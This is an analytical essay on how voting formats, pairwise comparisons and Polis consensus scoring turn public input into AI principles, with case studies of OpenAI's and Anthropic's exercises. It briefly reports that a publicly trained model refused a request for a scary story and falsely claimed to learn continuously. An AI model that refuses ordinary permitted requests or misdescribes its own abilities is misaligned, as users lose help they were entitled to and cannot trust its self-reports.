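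The effect of an unequal distribution of tokens depends heavily on the voting method. Suppose 20 people have 400 tokens each and 80 people have 25 each. With weighted voting, the twenty control 80% of the votes. With quadratic voting, if everybody puts all their tokens on one option, each of the twenty casts 20 votes and each of the eighty casts 5. Both groups then have 400 votes, so the twenty control half of the total. Someone could get around this by spreading their tokens over several accounts, so a platform needs to know that each account belongs to a different person.

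The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants gave to each option.

| Voting method and tokens | More facts | Analyse emotions | User feedback | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | **43.0%** | 26.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | **32.7%** | 30.8% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, equal | **39.4%** | 29.3% | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | **40.4%** | 24.2% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

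According to the abstract, voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but the four options finished in the same order in every condition. The lead of "more facts" shrank to about two points with quadratic voting and unequal tokens. However, each condition had only 27 to 30 people, and their answers varied widely. Judging by the published spreads, chance could easily explain the ten-point gap in support for "more facts" between the two quadratic groups. The published figures, which do not quite add up to 100%, are averages of individual shares rather than final tallies. The tallies also depend on how many tokens each person had and how the method converted them into votes.

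The effects on how people felt about the process were clearer. Participants with equal tokens rated political equality about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. Sharma and colleagues also report that quadratic voting and equal tokens made people less worried about unexpected outcomes. Average satisfaction with the voting process ranged from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5 across the four groups and was highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens.

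The paper also claims that quadratic voting gave marginalised voices significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have done. The experiment cannot show this, because none of its conditions used one person, one vote. The claim is plausible in theory, but it depends on which voting method quadratic voting is compared with. Suppose 30 people spend their whole budget supporting a proposal, while 70 people who care equally about four issues spend a quarter of theirs opposing it. The totals below use these invented figures.

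| Method | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 30 | **70** |
| Quadratic votes, 100 credits each | 300 | **350** |
| Linear points, 100 each | **3,000** | 1,750 |

Quadratic voting brings the minority much closer to winning than one person, one vote does, but linear points let it win. Sharma and colleagues compared quadratic voting with weighted voting, which gives a single-minded minority even more influence when everyone has the same number of tokens.

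Sharma, Kwon and colleagues describe an earlier trial of the platform in *Inclusive.AI*. Half of the trial's 183 participants were in the United States and half were in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. It focused on groups that developers often overlook, including people with visual impairments. Participants discussed an image that an AI system had produced from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", then voted on how the system should handle stereotypes. The four conditions had the same structure as in the later study.

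Published figures for 102 of these participants show one sizeable difference between the methods. People gave about 15% of their tokens to using additional information about the user under quadratic voting, compared with about 27% under weighted voting. The overall effect of the voting method was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.022), but not in one that allowed the effect to depend on how the researchers had distributed the tokens. The paper reports that different methods produced different winners, but among these 102 people, tracking and applying users' preferences had the highest average share in all four conditions.

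Both trials were too small to show reliably how a budget changes the result, and neither was designed to represent a national population. In the 2025 study, 51% of participants were Democrats and 22% were Republicans. Republicans seemed less keen on adding facts and keener on user feedback, but neither difference was statistically significant. Every participant voted once, on four fairly uncontroversial options. Nobody identified an opposed minority beforehand to track its influence on the result.

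## Pairwise comparisons and rankings

In pairwise comparisons, participants don't have to divide a budget of points. They see two options, choose one and move on to the next pair. They can stop whenever they like, and the list of options can be long because nobody has to read all of it. The organisers then have the difficult task of combining thousands of separate choices into one ranking.

### Win rates

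The simplest method is to count how often each option wins. If participants compare "warns about risks" with other options 400 times and choose it 300 times, its win rate is 75%. When participants compare every pair of options equally often, ranking by win rate gives the same order as the Borda count.

*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes All Our Ideas, a free website the two built to run such surveys. Each survey has a single question. Participants see randomly drawn pairs of options and either choose one from each pair or answer "I can't decide". They can also add their own options, which later participants see if the organisers approve them. Because participants can't choose which pairs they see, someone who wants to promote one option may have to judge many pairs before it appears.

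The New York City mayor's office used the site in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city. The office started with 25 ideas, and over about four months 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 more ideas. Participants contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. Their ideas scored lower on average than the office's, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so some scored at the very top and others at the very bottom.

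The website scores each option by adding one to its wins and one to its losses, then calculating the percentage of wins. A new option therefore starts at 50. An option with three wins and one loss scores 67, while one with 300 wins and 100 losses scores 75, because the added win and loss have little effect on a large total.

Salganik and Levy point out two weaknesses in this formula. Someone who answers 100 pairs has 100 times as much influence as someone who answers one, and beating a popular option counts no more than beating an unpopular one. They also built a slower statistical model that estimates how much each participant values each option and then weights every participant equally. In the two surveys they studied, the two methods' scores had a correlation of about 0.95, so using the formula made little difference overall. It could make more difference in a survey whose most active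 participants have unusual opinions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model takes the strength of an option's rivals into account. It gives each option a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one option will beat the other. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability that someone chooses A over B is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the choices people made as likely as possible.

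In the example of 100 people, seventy rank caution first, candour second and deference third, and thirty rank them in the opposite order. If everyone compares every pair, the majority's preferred option wins each comparison 70 to 30. The best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for caution, 0 for candour and −0.58 for deference. The table compares the model's predictions with the choices in this invented population.

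| Comparison | People choosing the first value | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Caution or candour | 70% | 64% |
| Candour or deference | 70% | 64% |
| Caution or deference | 70% | 76% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the predictions for each value average out to its actual win rate. Caution's two predicted results, for example, are 64% and 76%, which average 70%. Halpern and colleagues use this property to prove the model's link with the Borda count. They add that Borda favours options that many people find acceptable over options with fewer but stronger supporters. Critics object that this rewards blandness, which is a reasonable worry when the options are chatbot replies.

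### What pooling hides

The fit above pools everyone's answers into one set without recording who gave which, so it cannot distinguish the thirty people from everyone else. A 70% win rate could come from 70 people who always choose caution and 30 who never do, or from 100 people who each choose it seven times out of ten. Both populations produce the same pooled answers and the same scores. But a cautious assistant would suit most people reasonably well in the population where everyone wavers, while in the divided population it would disappoint the same thirty people every time.

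Training can then magnify the majority's lead. In the standard formula, given by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the model's initial probability of giving each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose an assistant is initially equally likely to give a cautious or a deferential reply to the request for a fasting plan, and each reply has the score of the corresponding value. If β is 1, the trained assistant gives the cautious reply 76% of the time. If β is 3, it does so 97% of the time, although 30% of the population would prefer the deferential reply.

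As a remedy, organisers can keep a participant identifier with each answer and fit scores for each person or group before combining anything, as Salganik and Levy do in their slower model. This works only if each person answers enough questions or the organisers fill the gaps with estimates from other people's answers. Such estimates tend to make people with few answers look more typical than they are.

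### One person's weights

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to one person's choices can also fail to produce finite scores. If someone chooses caution every time it appears, raising caution's score always improves the fit. A simple alternative is to divide the number of comparisons each value wins by the total number of comparisons. The results add up to 1 and can serve as a weight profile.

With five values there are ten pairs, and each value appears in four of them. A value that wins all four gets a weight of 4/10, so no weight can exceed 0.4, however much the person cares about that value. This limit falls as the number of values grows. It matters in practice because a 2026 study of how well combined results represent the participants uses ten value pairs.

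| Values on the list | Pairs | Pairs containing each value | Highest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **0.67** |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | **0.40** |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | **0.20** |

The lower weights are fixed too. Anyone whose ranking of five values is consistent gets weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, from top to bottom. With three values, people with point profiles of (40, 35, 25) and (90, 8, 2) both get weights of (67, 33, 0). The bottom value gets zero weight even if the person gave it a quarter of their points.

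This matters most for a group with strong feelings about one value. When the 100 people compare values instead of dividing points, the average profile, calculated from the invented profiles, is (67, 33, 0) for the seventy and (0, 33, 67) for the thirty.

| Format | Caution | Candour | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 43.5 | 25.5 | **31.0** |
| Comparisons | 46.7 | 33.3 | **20.0** |

Switching from points to comparisons moves deference from second place to last, though nobody has changed their mind. The thirty could give it 80 with points, but it gets only 67 from them with comparisons, and its score from the seventy drops from 10 to zero.

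The limit also depends on how the organisers handle inconsistent answers. Suppose they ask about each of the ten pairs twice, reversing the options the second time, and drop any pair on which a person's answers conflict. They then divide each value's wins by the number of pairs that remain. The table shows the weight caution gets from someone who chooses it in every remaining pair that contains it.

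| Pairs dropped | Calculation | Weight of caution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/10 | **0.40** |
| Three that do not contain caution | 4/7 | **0.57** |
| All six that do not contain caution | 4/4 | **1.00** |
| Two that contain caution | 2/8 | **0.25** |

Someone who cares only about caution might answer the other six pairs at random. On average, half of those pairs would get conflicting answers, and dropping them would raise caution's weight to about 0.57, which is closer to that person's real view. But someone who was tired by the end could get the same result. Two people who feel equally strongly about caution can also end up with different weights because one answered questions about other values more carefully. If the organisers keep dividing by ten, the maximum stays at 0.4, but the weights no longer add up to 1. The organisers should choose a method before they see the answers and report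 how many pairs they dropped.

### The 2023 assembly on AI risks

In the June 2023 exercise with OpenAI, 1,000 Americans used All Our Ideas to compare statements about how to make AI safe. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives the full results. The organisers wrote 92 statements and accepted 44 from participants, making 136 in total and 9,180 possible pairs. Participants could therefore judge statements that others had added, which is an advantage over CoVal, where, as OpenAI notes, only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it.

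Participants wrote all five of the top statements. The winner, with a score of 67, was about making sure people understand AI systems and do not rely too much on something they do not understand. A call for sufficient regulation scored 66. At the other end, a proposal to get rid of regulations and "let it run wild" scored 20. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, ahead of every category about a particular risk.

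The organisers concluded that people "categorically reject" an unregulated approach. The scores suggest that most participants disliked it, but a score of 20 could also mean that one participant in five preferred it to almost anything else. A low score also does not always mean that people disagreed with a statement. Making sure that people do not become too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, one of the five lowest results. Participants may have thought this was a good aim but less important than preventing violence.

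A related criticism in *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) is that pairwise surveys may not be useful when options can deserve equal weight or when choosing one does not mean giving up another. For example, a developer can both study overreliance and try to detect hate speech. Asking about each concern separately would be more informative for finding out which ones the public shares, while comparisons are better suited to deciding which to tackle first.

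The wording and selection of statements also affected the results. The winning statement combined two concerns, understanding and overreliance, so readers cannot tell from its score which concern people were voting for. "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored only 35, but participants could have wanted strict rules and still objected to the comparison. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI". This was sensible for an exercise meant to guide the testing of AI systems, but it left people who oppose AI altogether with no statement to vote for.

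Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable. One said that satellite navigation had stopped people memorising routes, and that she could see herself becoming dependent on AI in a similar way. In its response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. Most of the rest of the response described work already under way, so it is hard to identify anything OpenAI did because of the vote.

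### OpenAI's ranking survey

In its 2025 survey, OpenAI asked participants to rank four replies at a time instead of comparing two. Each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, and these cannot contradict one another, as they would if a participant preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three replies to represent different realistic opinions and added one from GPT-4o, an earlier model. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

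Participants agreed about 80% of the time with the Model Spec Ranker, the AI model that OpenAI used to apply its Model Spec, and agreement was particularly high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. If the 80% counts agreement on pairs of replies, guessing would give 50%, and a ranking of four replies that swapped two neighbours in the ranker's order would give 83%. Many people could therefore have preferred a different reply from the ranker's first choice and still averaged 80%, as long as they agreed with it about which replies were worst.

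The ranker may also have agreed with people for reasons that had little to do with the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranker on human preference data, which probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. The Spec is also open to interpretation, so another model could rank the replies differently and agree with people more or less often.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, an AI model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker's answers closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and suggested changes, then an AI model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs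 of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But a researcher could not read every response if the survey grew much larger.

According to the website LLMBase (2025), OpenAI adopted a change concerning political content for a broad audience but declined to adopt changes concerning political content tailored to particular people and erotica for adults. OpenAI says its reviewers considered practical constraints and risks that the data did not show, including whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. It also says that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

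These are fair reasons for caution, but they also show a limitation of the survey. OpenAI asked participants about single replies and relied on its own judgement about the consequences of a general rule, when it could have asked them about the rule too. A participant may find one persuasive political message harmless and still not want an assistant to produce a million of them, each written for a different voter.

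### Priorities about a whole rule

Flanigan and Si (2026) examine this problem mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They consider one person who wants an automated system to follow a good rule, where a rule specifies what to do in every possible case. The person has several priorities, each of which gives a ranking of whole rules. But a pairwise comparison usually concerns a single case, so the person has to say which of two outcomes is better in that case without knowing what the system will do in the others.

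This is no obstacle for some priorities. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible can judge each emergency separately. But suppose a system has two gifts to hand out, one at a time, to Ana or Ben, and a participant wants each to get one. Ana should get the first gift if Ben will get the second, but not if she will get the second herself. If the participant weighs both possibilities equally, wanting equal shares gives them no reason to choose either person for the first gift.

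Suppose that the participant puts 90% of their weight on equal shares and 10% on helping Ana. In both comparisons the wish for equality cancels out, so the small preference for Ana determines the answer. A standard learning method would infer that the system should give Ana both gifts. If equality scores 1 when each person gets one gift and 0 otherwise, and helping Ana scores the share of gifts that she receives, the participant would value giving Ana both gifts at 0.10 and giving each person one gift at 0.95.

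Flanigan and Si prove a general version of this result. If a priority cancels out exactly in every comparison, removing it changes only how noisy the person's answers are. More comparisons of the same kind cannot reveal it, even to a researcher who suspects it exists. Their examples of priorities that can cancel out this way include egalitarianism, proportionality and equal treatment. Other priorities cancel out only partly, and a method that ignores this can misinterpret the answers.

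Political even-handedness in an AI assistant would be an example of equal treatment. A participant might not mind whether an assistant writes attack speeches, as long as it treats both parties alike. They could not usefully say whether it should write one against a politician from one party without knowing whether it would write one against a politician from the other.

The same applies to anyone who wants proportional treatment of a minority. Suppose one of the seventy cautious people believes that the thirty should get their way in three out of ten contested cases. If the organisers ask about the ten cases one at a time, that person may choose the cautious reply every time, because no particular case has to be one of the three that the thirty win. The organisers would wrongly conclude that this person wants the majority to win every time.

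The proof depends on participants giving equal consideration to every way the system might behave elsewhere, but real people probably make assumptions about that behaviour. Someone who believes that an assistant already favours one party may answer to correct the imbalance, and their answers would then reflect a mix of their concern for fairness and their beliefs about the assistant. Organisers can reduce the problem by showing both political requests together, or by asking people to compare complete sets of decisions. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those to interpret their comparisons.

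### When people cannot decide

Forced comparisons can also mislead when all of a person's priorities concern single cases. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where no priority gives much reason to prefer either option, from conflict, where there are strong reasons on both sides. They represent the reasons for each option as a number. A person is indifferent if the sum of the two numbers is small, and in conflict if the sum is large but the difference is small in comparison.

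Suppose someone's concern for caution gives a strength of 0.45 to adding warnings to the fasting plan, and their belief in deference gives 0.40 to leaving them out. These strengths total 0.85 but differ by only 0.05, so the person may be unable to choose. The same person might have a strength of 0.02 for one greeting and 0.01 for another, and not care which the assistant uses. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences, 0.05 and 0.01, so it predicts close to even odds in both cases. Yet a developer might want to let users choose whether to see warnings, and would have no need to add a setting for the greeting.

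When people torn between priorities have to answer, they may choose at random, favour the same side every time or follow whichever priority matters most to them. Flanigan and Si simulated people who behaved in these ways and measured how well a learning method recovered their priorities. Recovery was much worse on some measures and modestly worse on others.

When the simulated people could also report that they could not decide, the method needed considerably fewer questions to learn their priorities accurately. An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice. Choosing the version with warnings shows that caution outweighs deference in this case, but not by how much, whereas indecision caused by conflict shows that the two are nearly balanced. The method also learned faster when people could report indecision but not whether it came from conflict or indifference.

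It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to a real survey. The simulations assume that the researchers already know which features of a case could matter and that each priority concerns one feature. Flanigan and Si offer some evidence that people can report indecision, but the measured gain in learning comes from simulated respondents. Real participants might choose "I can't decide" because they are tired or dislike the question, and they might differ in how hard a choice has to be before they give up on it.

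Flanigan and Si study one person at a time, so they leave aside how to combine undecided answers across people. The score on the All Our Ideas website counts only wins and losses. Halpern and colleagues mention counting a tie as half a win for each side, but that would treat someone torn over the fasting plan the same as someone who has no opinion about it. Organisers could avoid this by offering "both matter too much to choose" and "neither matters to me" as separate answers, and publishing how many people gave each.

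## Approval and agree-or-disagree ballots

Unlike pairwise comparisons, ballots let people judge each statement separately. This is usually quicker, but it doesn't settle which principle should take priority when two conflict.

### What each ballot records

Approval ballots record only which options voters find acceptable. On an agree-or-disagree ballot, voters see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. On a score ballot, voters rate each option, for example from 1 to 10. "Cumulative ballot" is another name for linear points.

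| Ballot | What organisers count | Does it show opposition? | Does it show intensity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Marks for each option | No, a blank can mean dislike or indifference | No |
| Agree, disagree or pass | Votes of each kind | Yes | No |
| Score | Total or average rating | Only if the scale has a negative side | Yes, but people can rate everything highly |
| Cumulative | Points for each option | No | Yes, relative to the other options |

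On an agree-or-disagree ballot, the thirty people who give deference 80 points and caution 5 could vote against a statement about warnings, but each vote would count the same as one from someone who finds warnings mildly annoying. Only a cumulative ballot would let them put all their influence behind deference.

Some organisers limit how many points a voter can give to one option. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, describes a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on how to spend 50,000 francs. Each of the 1,703 voters had 10 points to divide among at least three of 33 projects, so they could give no project more than eight. A rule like this weakens a minority with a single demand. Thirty people who care about only one principle could give it 240 points instead of 300, and would have to give the other 60 to principles they do not care about.

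### How Polis forms opinion groups

Polis is an open-source platform for agree-or-disagree votes, and Taiwan has used it to consult people about regulating Uber. Organisers ask a question and write a few "seed" statements to start the conversation. Participants vote on these and can add their own statements for others to vote on, subject to moderation.

The software also looks for opinion groups, or people who tend to vote alike. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The software records votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

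Next, the software places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike tend to be close together. A method called k-means then sorts people into groups around central points. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that separates people most clearly. It therefore always reports between two and five groups, even if everyone broadly agrees.

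Filling in missing votes makes people who cast few votes look too typical, so Small and colleagues adjust those people's positions on the map. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes another option, predicting the missing votes from patterns in the votes people cast. A two-dimensional map can also hide a disagreement that has little to do with the two main ones. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect groups.

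In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the votes alone are not enough to reproduce the published groups, partly because the software starts each calculation from the previous results. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis uses the groups to calculate a score called group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member will agree with a statement:

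P(agree) = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they make little difference once many people have. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together, so the result is high only if every group tends to agree.

Suppose a conversation has one group of 800 people and another of 200, and everyone votes on two statements. The figures are invented.

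| Statement | Support among the 800 | Support among the 200 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with the larger group only | 90% | 20% | **76%** | 0.18 |
| Fairly popular with both groups | 70% | 70% | 70% | **0.49** |

A simple count would put the first statement ahead, but its score is less than half the second's. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the scoring is designed so that even one small group, if united against a statement, can stop it from scoring highly.

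The ballot records opposition, but the score does not use it. "All votes" includes passes, so a statement with 70% agreement scores the same whether the other 30% object or have no opinion. Scores also depend on the number of groups. Support of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. A cut-off that suits one conversation may therefore be much too strict for another.

Multiplying the groups' approval rates also gives each member of a small group more influence than each member of a large one. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups that make up 70% and 30% of the participants. Suppose 60 out of 100 participants support a statement. If support is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.36. If the whole smaller group and only 43% of the larger one support it, the score rises to 0.43. Remesh, another platform for collecting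 opinions, uses the lowest group's approval rate instead, so the first case scores higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.43.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic and CIP used Polis for their 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in detail in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post of the same name gives the team's reasons for many of its decisions.

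The team recruited 1,002 American adults who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people have heard of a product than have recently read about and discussed it, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in AI.

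Participants started with 21 seed statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding any of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing the votes by 1,002 people gives about 38.

| Stage | What remained | Who decided |
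|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | CIP |
| Scoring | 95 distinct ideas | Participants' votes, with a cut-off set by the team |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | The team |

CIP's moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically impossible to follow. Some of these decisions were debatable. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution would not give the model a way to do this. Knowing how many people wanted it could still have been useful to a developer.

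Polis found two opinion groups, which is the minimum it can report. The published groups had 708 and 386 members. These add up to more than 1,002 because they include participants whom the team later excluded as invalid. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The team took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the lengths because they did not know whether training would work with a very different document, and because it made the two resulting models easier to compare. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they are unrelated to how much public support a principle should have.

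With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85% support in each, or 72% in one if everyone in the other agrees. The 275 remaining statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes, the margin of error around 85% support is about ten percentage points either way, so chance could easily have decided whether a statement near the 0.723 cut-off was included.

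Three people then independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. For example, they reduced six statements about not hurting people to three. This kept duplicates from giving an idea extra weight. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and says it is unsure it made the right choice.

Finally, the team turned each statement into an instruction for choosing between two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They included every principle separately, without recording which ones mattered most to people or which should take priority when they conflicted.

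### What the training changed

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own constitution. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a model it offered at the time. Everything else was the same, including the training prompts. Anthropic later said that using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public principles may have had little to do with them.

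The public and standard models scored about the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a bias test, including age and race-related categories. The reduction was particularly large for disability, perhaps because the public constitution calls for replies that are accessible to disabled people. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

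Human raters also compared the models' replies and rated them about equally helpful. The models' harmlessness ratings differed by 22 points, but the paper labels the measure "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so readers cannot tell which model did better. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

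On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers matched real people's less well than the standard model's did. The gap was two to three percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. In 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. The 2024 paper's closest evidence is a set of example replies, some to prompts the team designed to bring out differences. When asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one, but the public model refused. The public model's constitution included "Choose the response that is least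 scary".

That example shows that a principle can pass the vote and still produce a result few voters would have expected. People who agreed that an AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threats, not of a user who wants a ghost story. The public constitution also favours replies that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to learn continuously, while the standard model explained that its knowledge came from its initial training. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, which could reveal such problems before training.

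CIP called the exercise a success and said it was more excited about the process than about the model. The results show that in 2023 a developer could train a working model on principles from the public. They give much less evidence of how well that model represented the people who voted.

### What the filter does to minorities

A principle with 76% support can fail if a smaller group opposes it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is not quite right to describe the exercise as a kind of majority rule. With the cut-off at 0.723, neither the larger group nor the smaller one could add a principle without the support of at least about 72% of the other, even if all its own members agreed.

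Suppose Polis puts the seventy cautious people and the thirty deferential people in separate groups. They vote on three statements, with the invented results below.

| Statement | Support among the seventy | Support among the thirty | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users about risks even if they did not ask | 90% | 10% | 66% | **0.09** |
| Do what users ask without adding warnings | 10% | 90% | 34% | **0.09** |
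| Be polite | 90% | 90% | 90% | **0.81** |

Only the politeness principle passes. The majority cannot impose warnings on the minority, but the principle the minority wants most also fails. The assistant still has to respond to the request for a fasting plan, and its reply will depend on the rest of its training. If that training makes it cautious, it will give the warnings the seventy wanted every time, even though their principle failed.

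In the 2023 exercise, Anthropic's own decisions helped to settle questions that the ballot had left open. Early versions of both models apologised for being inappropriate and harmful when a user just wrote "hey". The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. This was a reasonable fix, but it also changed the balance between caution and helpfulness, which the participants had not voted on.

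The same problem arose with a political disagreement. One excluded statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The organisers had written both as seed statements, but excluded them because they lacked consensus across the two groups.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* nevertheless includes a principle that favours the common good and others that favour freedom and autonomy. People in both groups evidently valued all of these. They disagreed about which should come first, and the constitution does not settle that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and say that these trade-offs need much more human input.

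They used the score to protect smaller groups from the "tyranny of the majority". They also argue that broad agreement makes a group less likely to reject the final document because it feels unrepresented. This is a good argument for using the score to write a document that everyone has to live with, but a less persuasive one for using it to find out what an assistant should do in contested cases, where the groups are least likely to agree.

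Huang and colleagues also suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides", since most statements attracted little disagreement, but many of the statements were very general. Under the final principles, an AI should choose the response that is "as smart as possible", "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable", and few people of any political persuasion would object to that. The filter is more likely to keep such principles than specific ones that might help to decide a difficult case.

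The team considered keeping all the statements and using the higher-scoring ones more often in training. This would have given contested principles some influence, though in the example above each would have had only a ninth of the weight given to politeness. Other rules reserve part of the final list for principles that a minority supports, in proportion to the minority's size.

A minority also gets no protection if the software does not identify it as a group. Suppose Polis divides the 100 people by some other disagreement, so that each group has the same mix of cautious and deferential people. Support for unrequested warnings is then 66% in both groups, and the statement's score rises from 0.09 to 0.44, although nobody has changed their vote. That is still below the 2023 cut-off, but well above the 0.12 for the statement against warnings.

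Blair and colleagues propose a way to score statements without relying on a single division into groups. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, divide people into those who approve of it and those who do not, and check how much support the statement being scored has on both sides. They then average the results. A minority that Polis overlooks could still affect the score whenever its members vote differently from everyone else. In tests on data from French presidential elections and Polis conversations, these scores were also less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own. But the scores still measure common ground, so a demand that only the minority supports would usually score badly.

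Polis's makers designed the score to help organisers find points of agreement in a report, whereas Huang and colleagues used it to decide which principles a model would learn. In the Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*, the makers note that people have reasonably asked whether Polis is for surveying a population or developing consensus. An organiser who wants to do both could publish the excluded statements with each group's support, so that developers can see where people disagreed as well as where they agreed.

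## Choosing between the formats

Points, comparisons and approval ballots give three different results for the 100 people in the example. The seventy each give caution 60 points, candour 30 and deference 10, while the thirty each give caution 5, candour 15 and deference 80. The table uses these invented weights, on the assumption that people approve any value to which they give at least 25 points.

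| Format and rule | Caution | Candour | Deference | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, averaged | 43.5 | 25.5 | 31.0 | Caution, deference, candour |
| Comparisons, majority verdict on each pair | 2 wins | 1 win | 0 wins | Caution, candour, deference |
| Approvals, added up | 70 | 70 | 30 | Caution and candour tied, then deference |

The points produce a ranking that none of the 100 people holds, because candour finishes last although everyone ranks it second. The 70 people who prefer candour to deference each give it 20 more points, a total of 1,400. The other 30 each give deference 65 more points than candour, a total of 1,950, so deference finishes ahead. If people in each group gave the same points but the group sizes changed, a minority of 24 would be enough to put deference above candour, but it would take 41 to put it above caution.

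Majority comparisons reproduce the majority's own order whatever the size of these gaps, and would do so even if the majority had only 51 members.

Approvals also don't show how strongly people feel, and they depend on where people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. In the next table, only that line changes.

| People approve anything worth at least | Caution | Candour | Deference |
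|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | **100** | **100** |
| 15 points | 70 | **100** | 30 |
| 25 points | **70** | **70** | 30 |
| 40 points | **70** | 0 | 30 |

Candour can finish first or last depending on which cut-offs voters use, even if nobody changes their mind. Real voters will use different cut-offs, and the organisers won't know what they are.

### When each result is defensible

Averaging points makes sense if a point means roughly the same to everyone and people answer honestly. A developer deciding how much effort to put into each value has good reason to care that the thirty feel more strongly about deference than the seventy do about candour.

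Majority comparisons are easier to defend when the developer needs an order of priority and doubts that one person's 80 points can be compared with another's. They give everyone the same say on each pair, but the same seventy people win all three contests.

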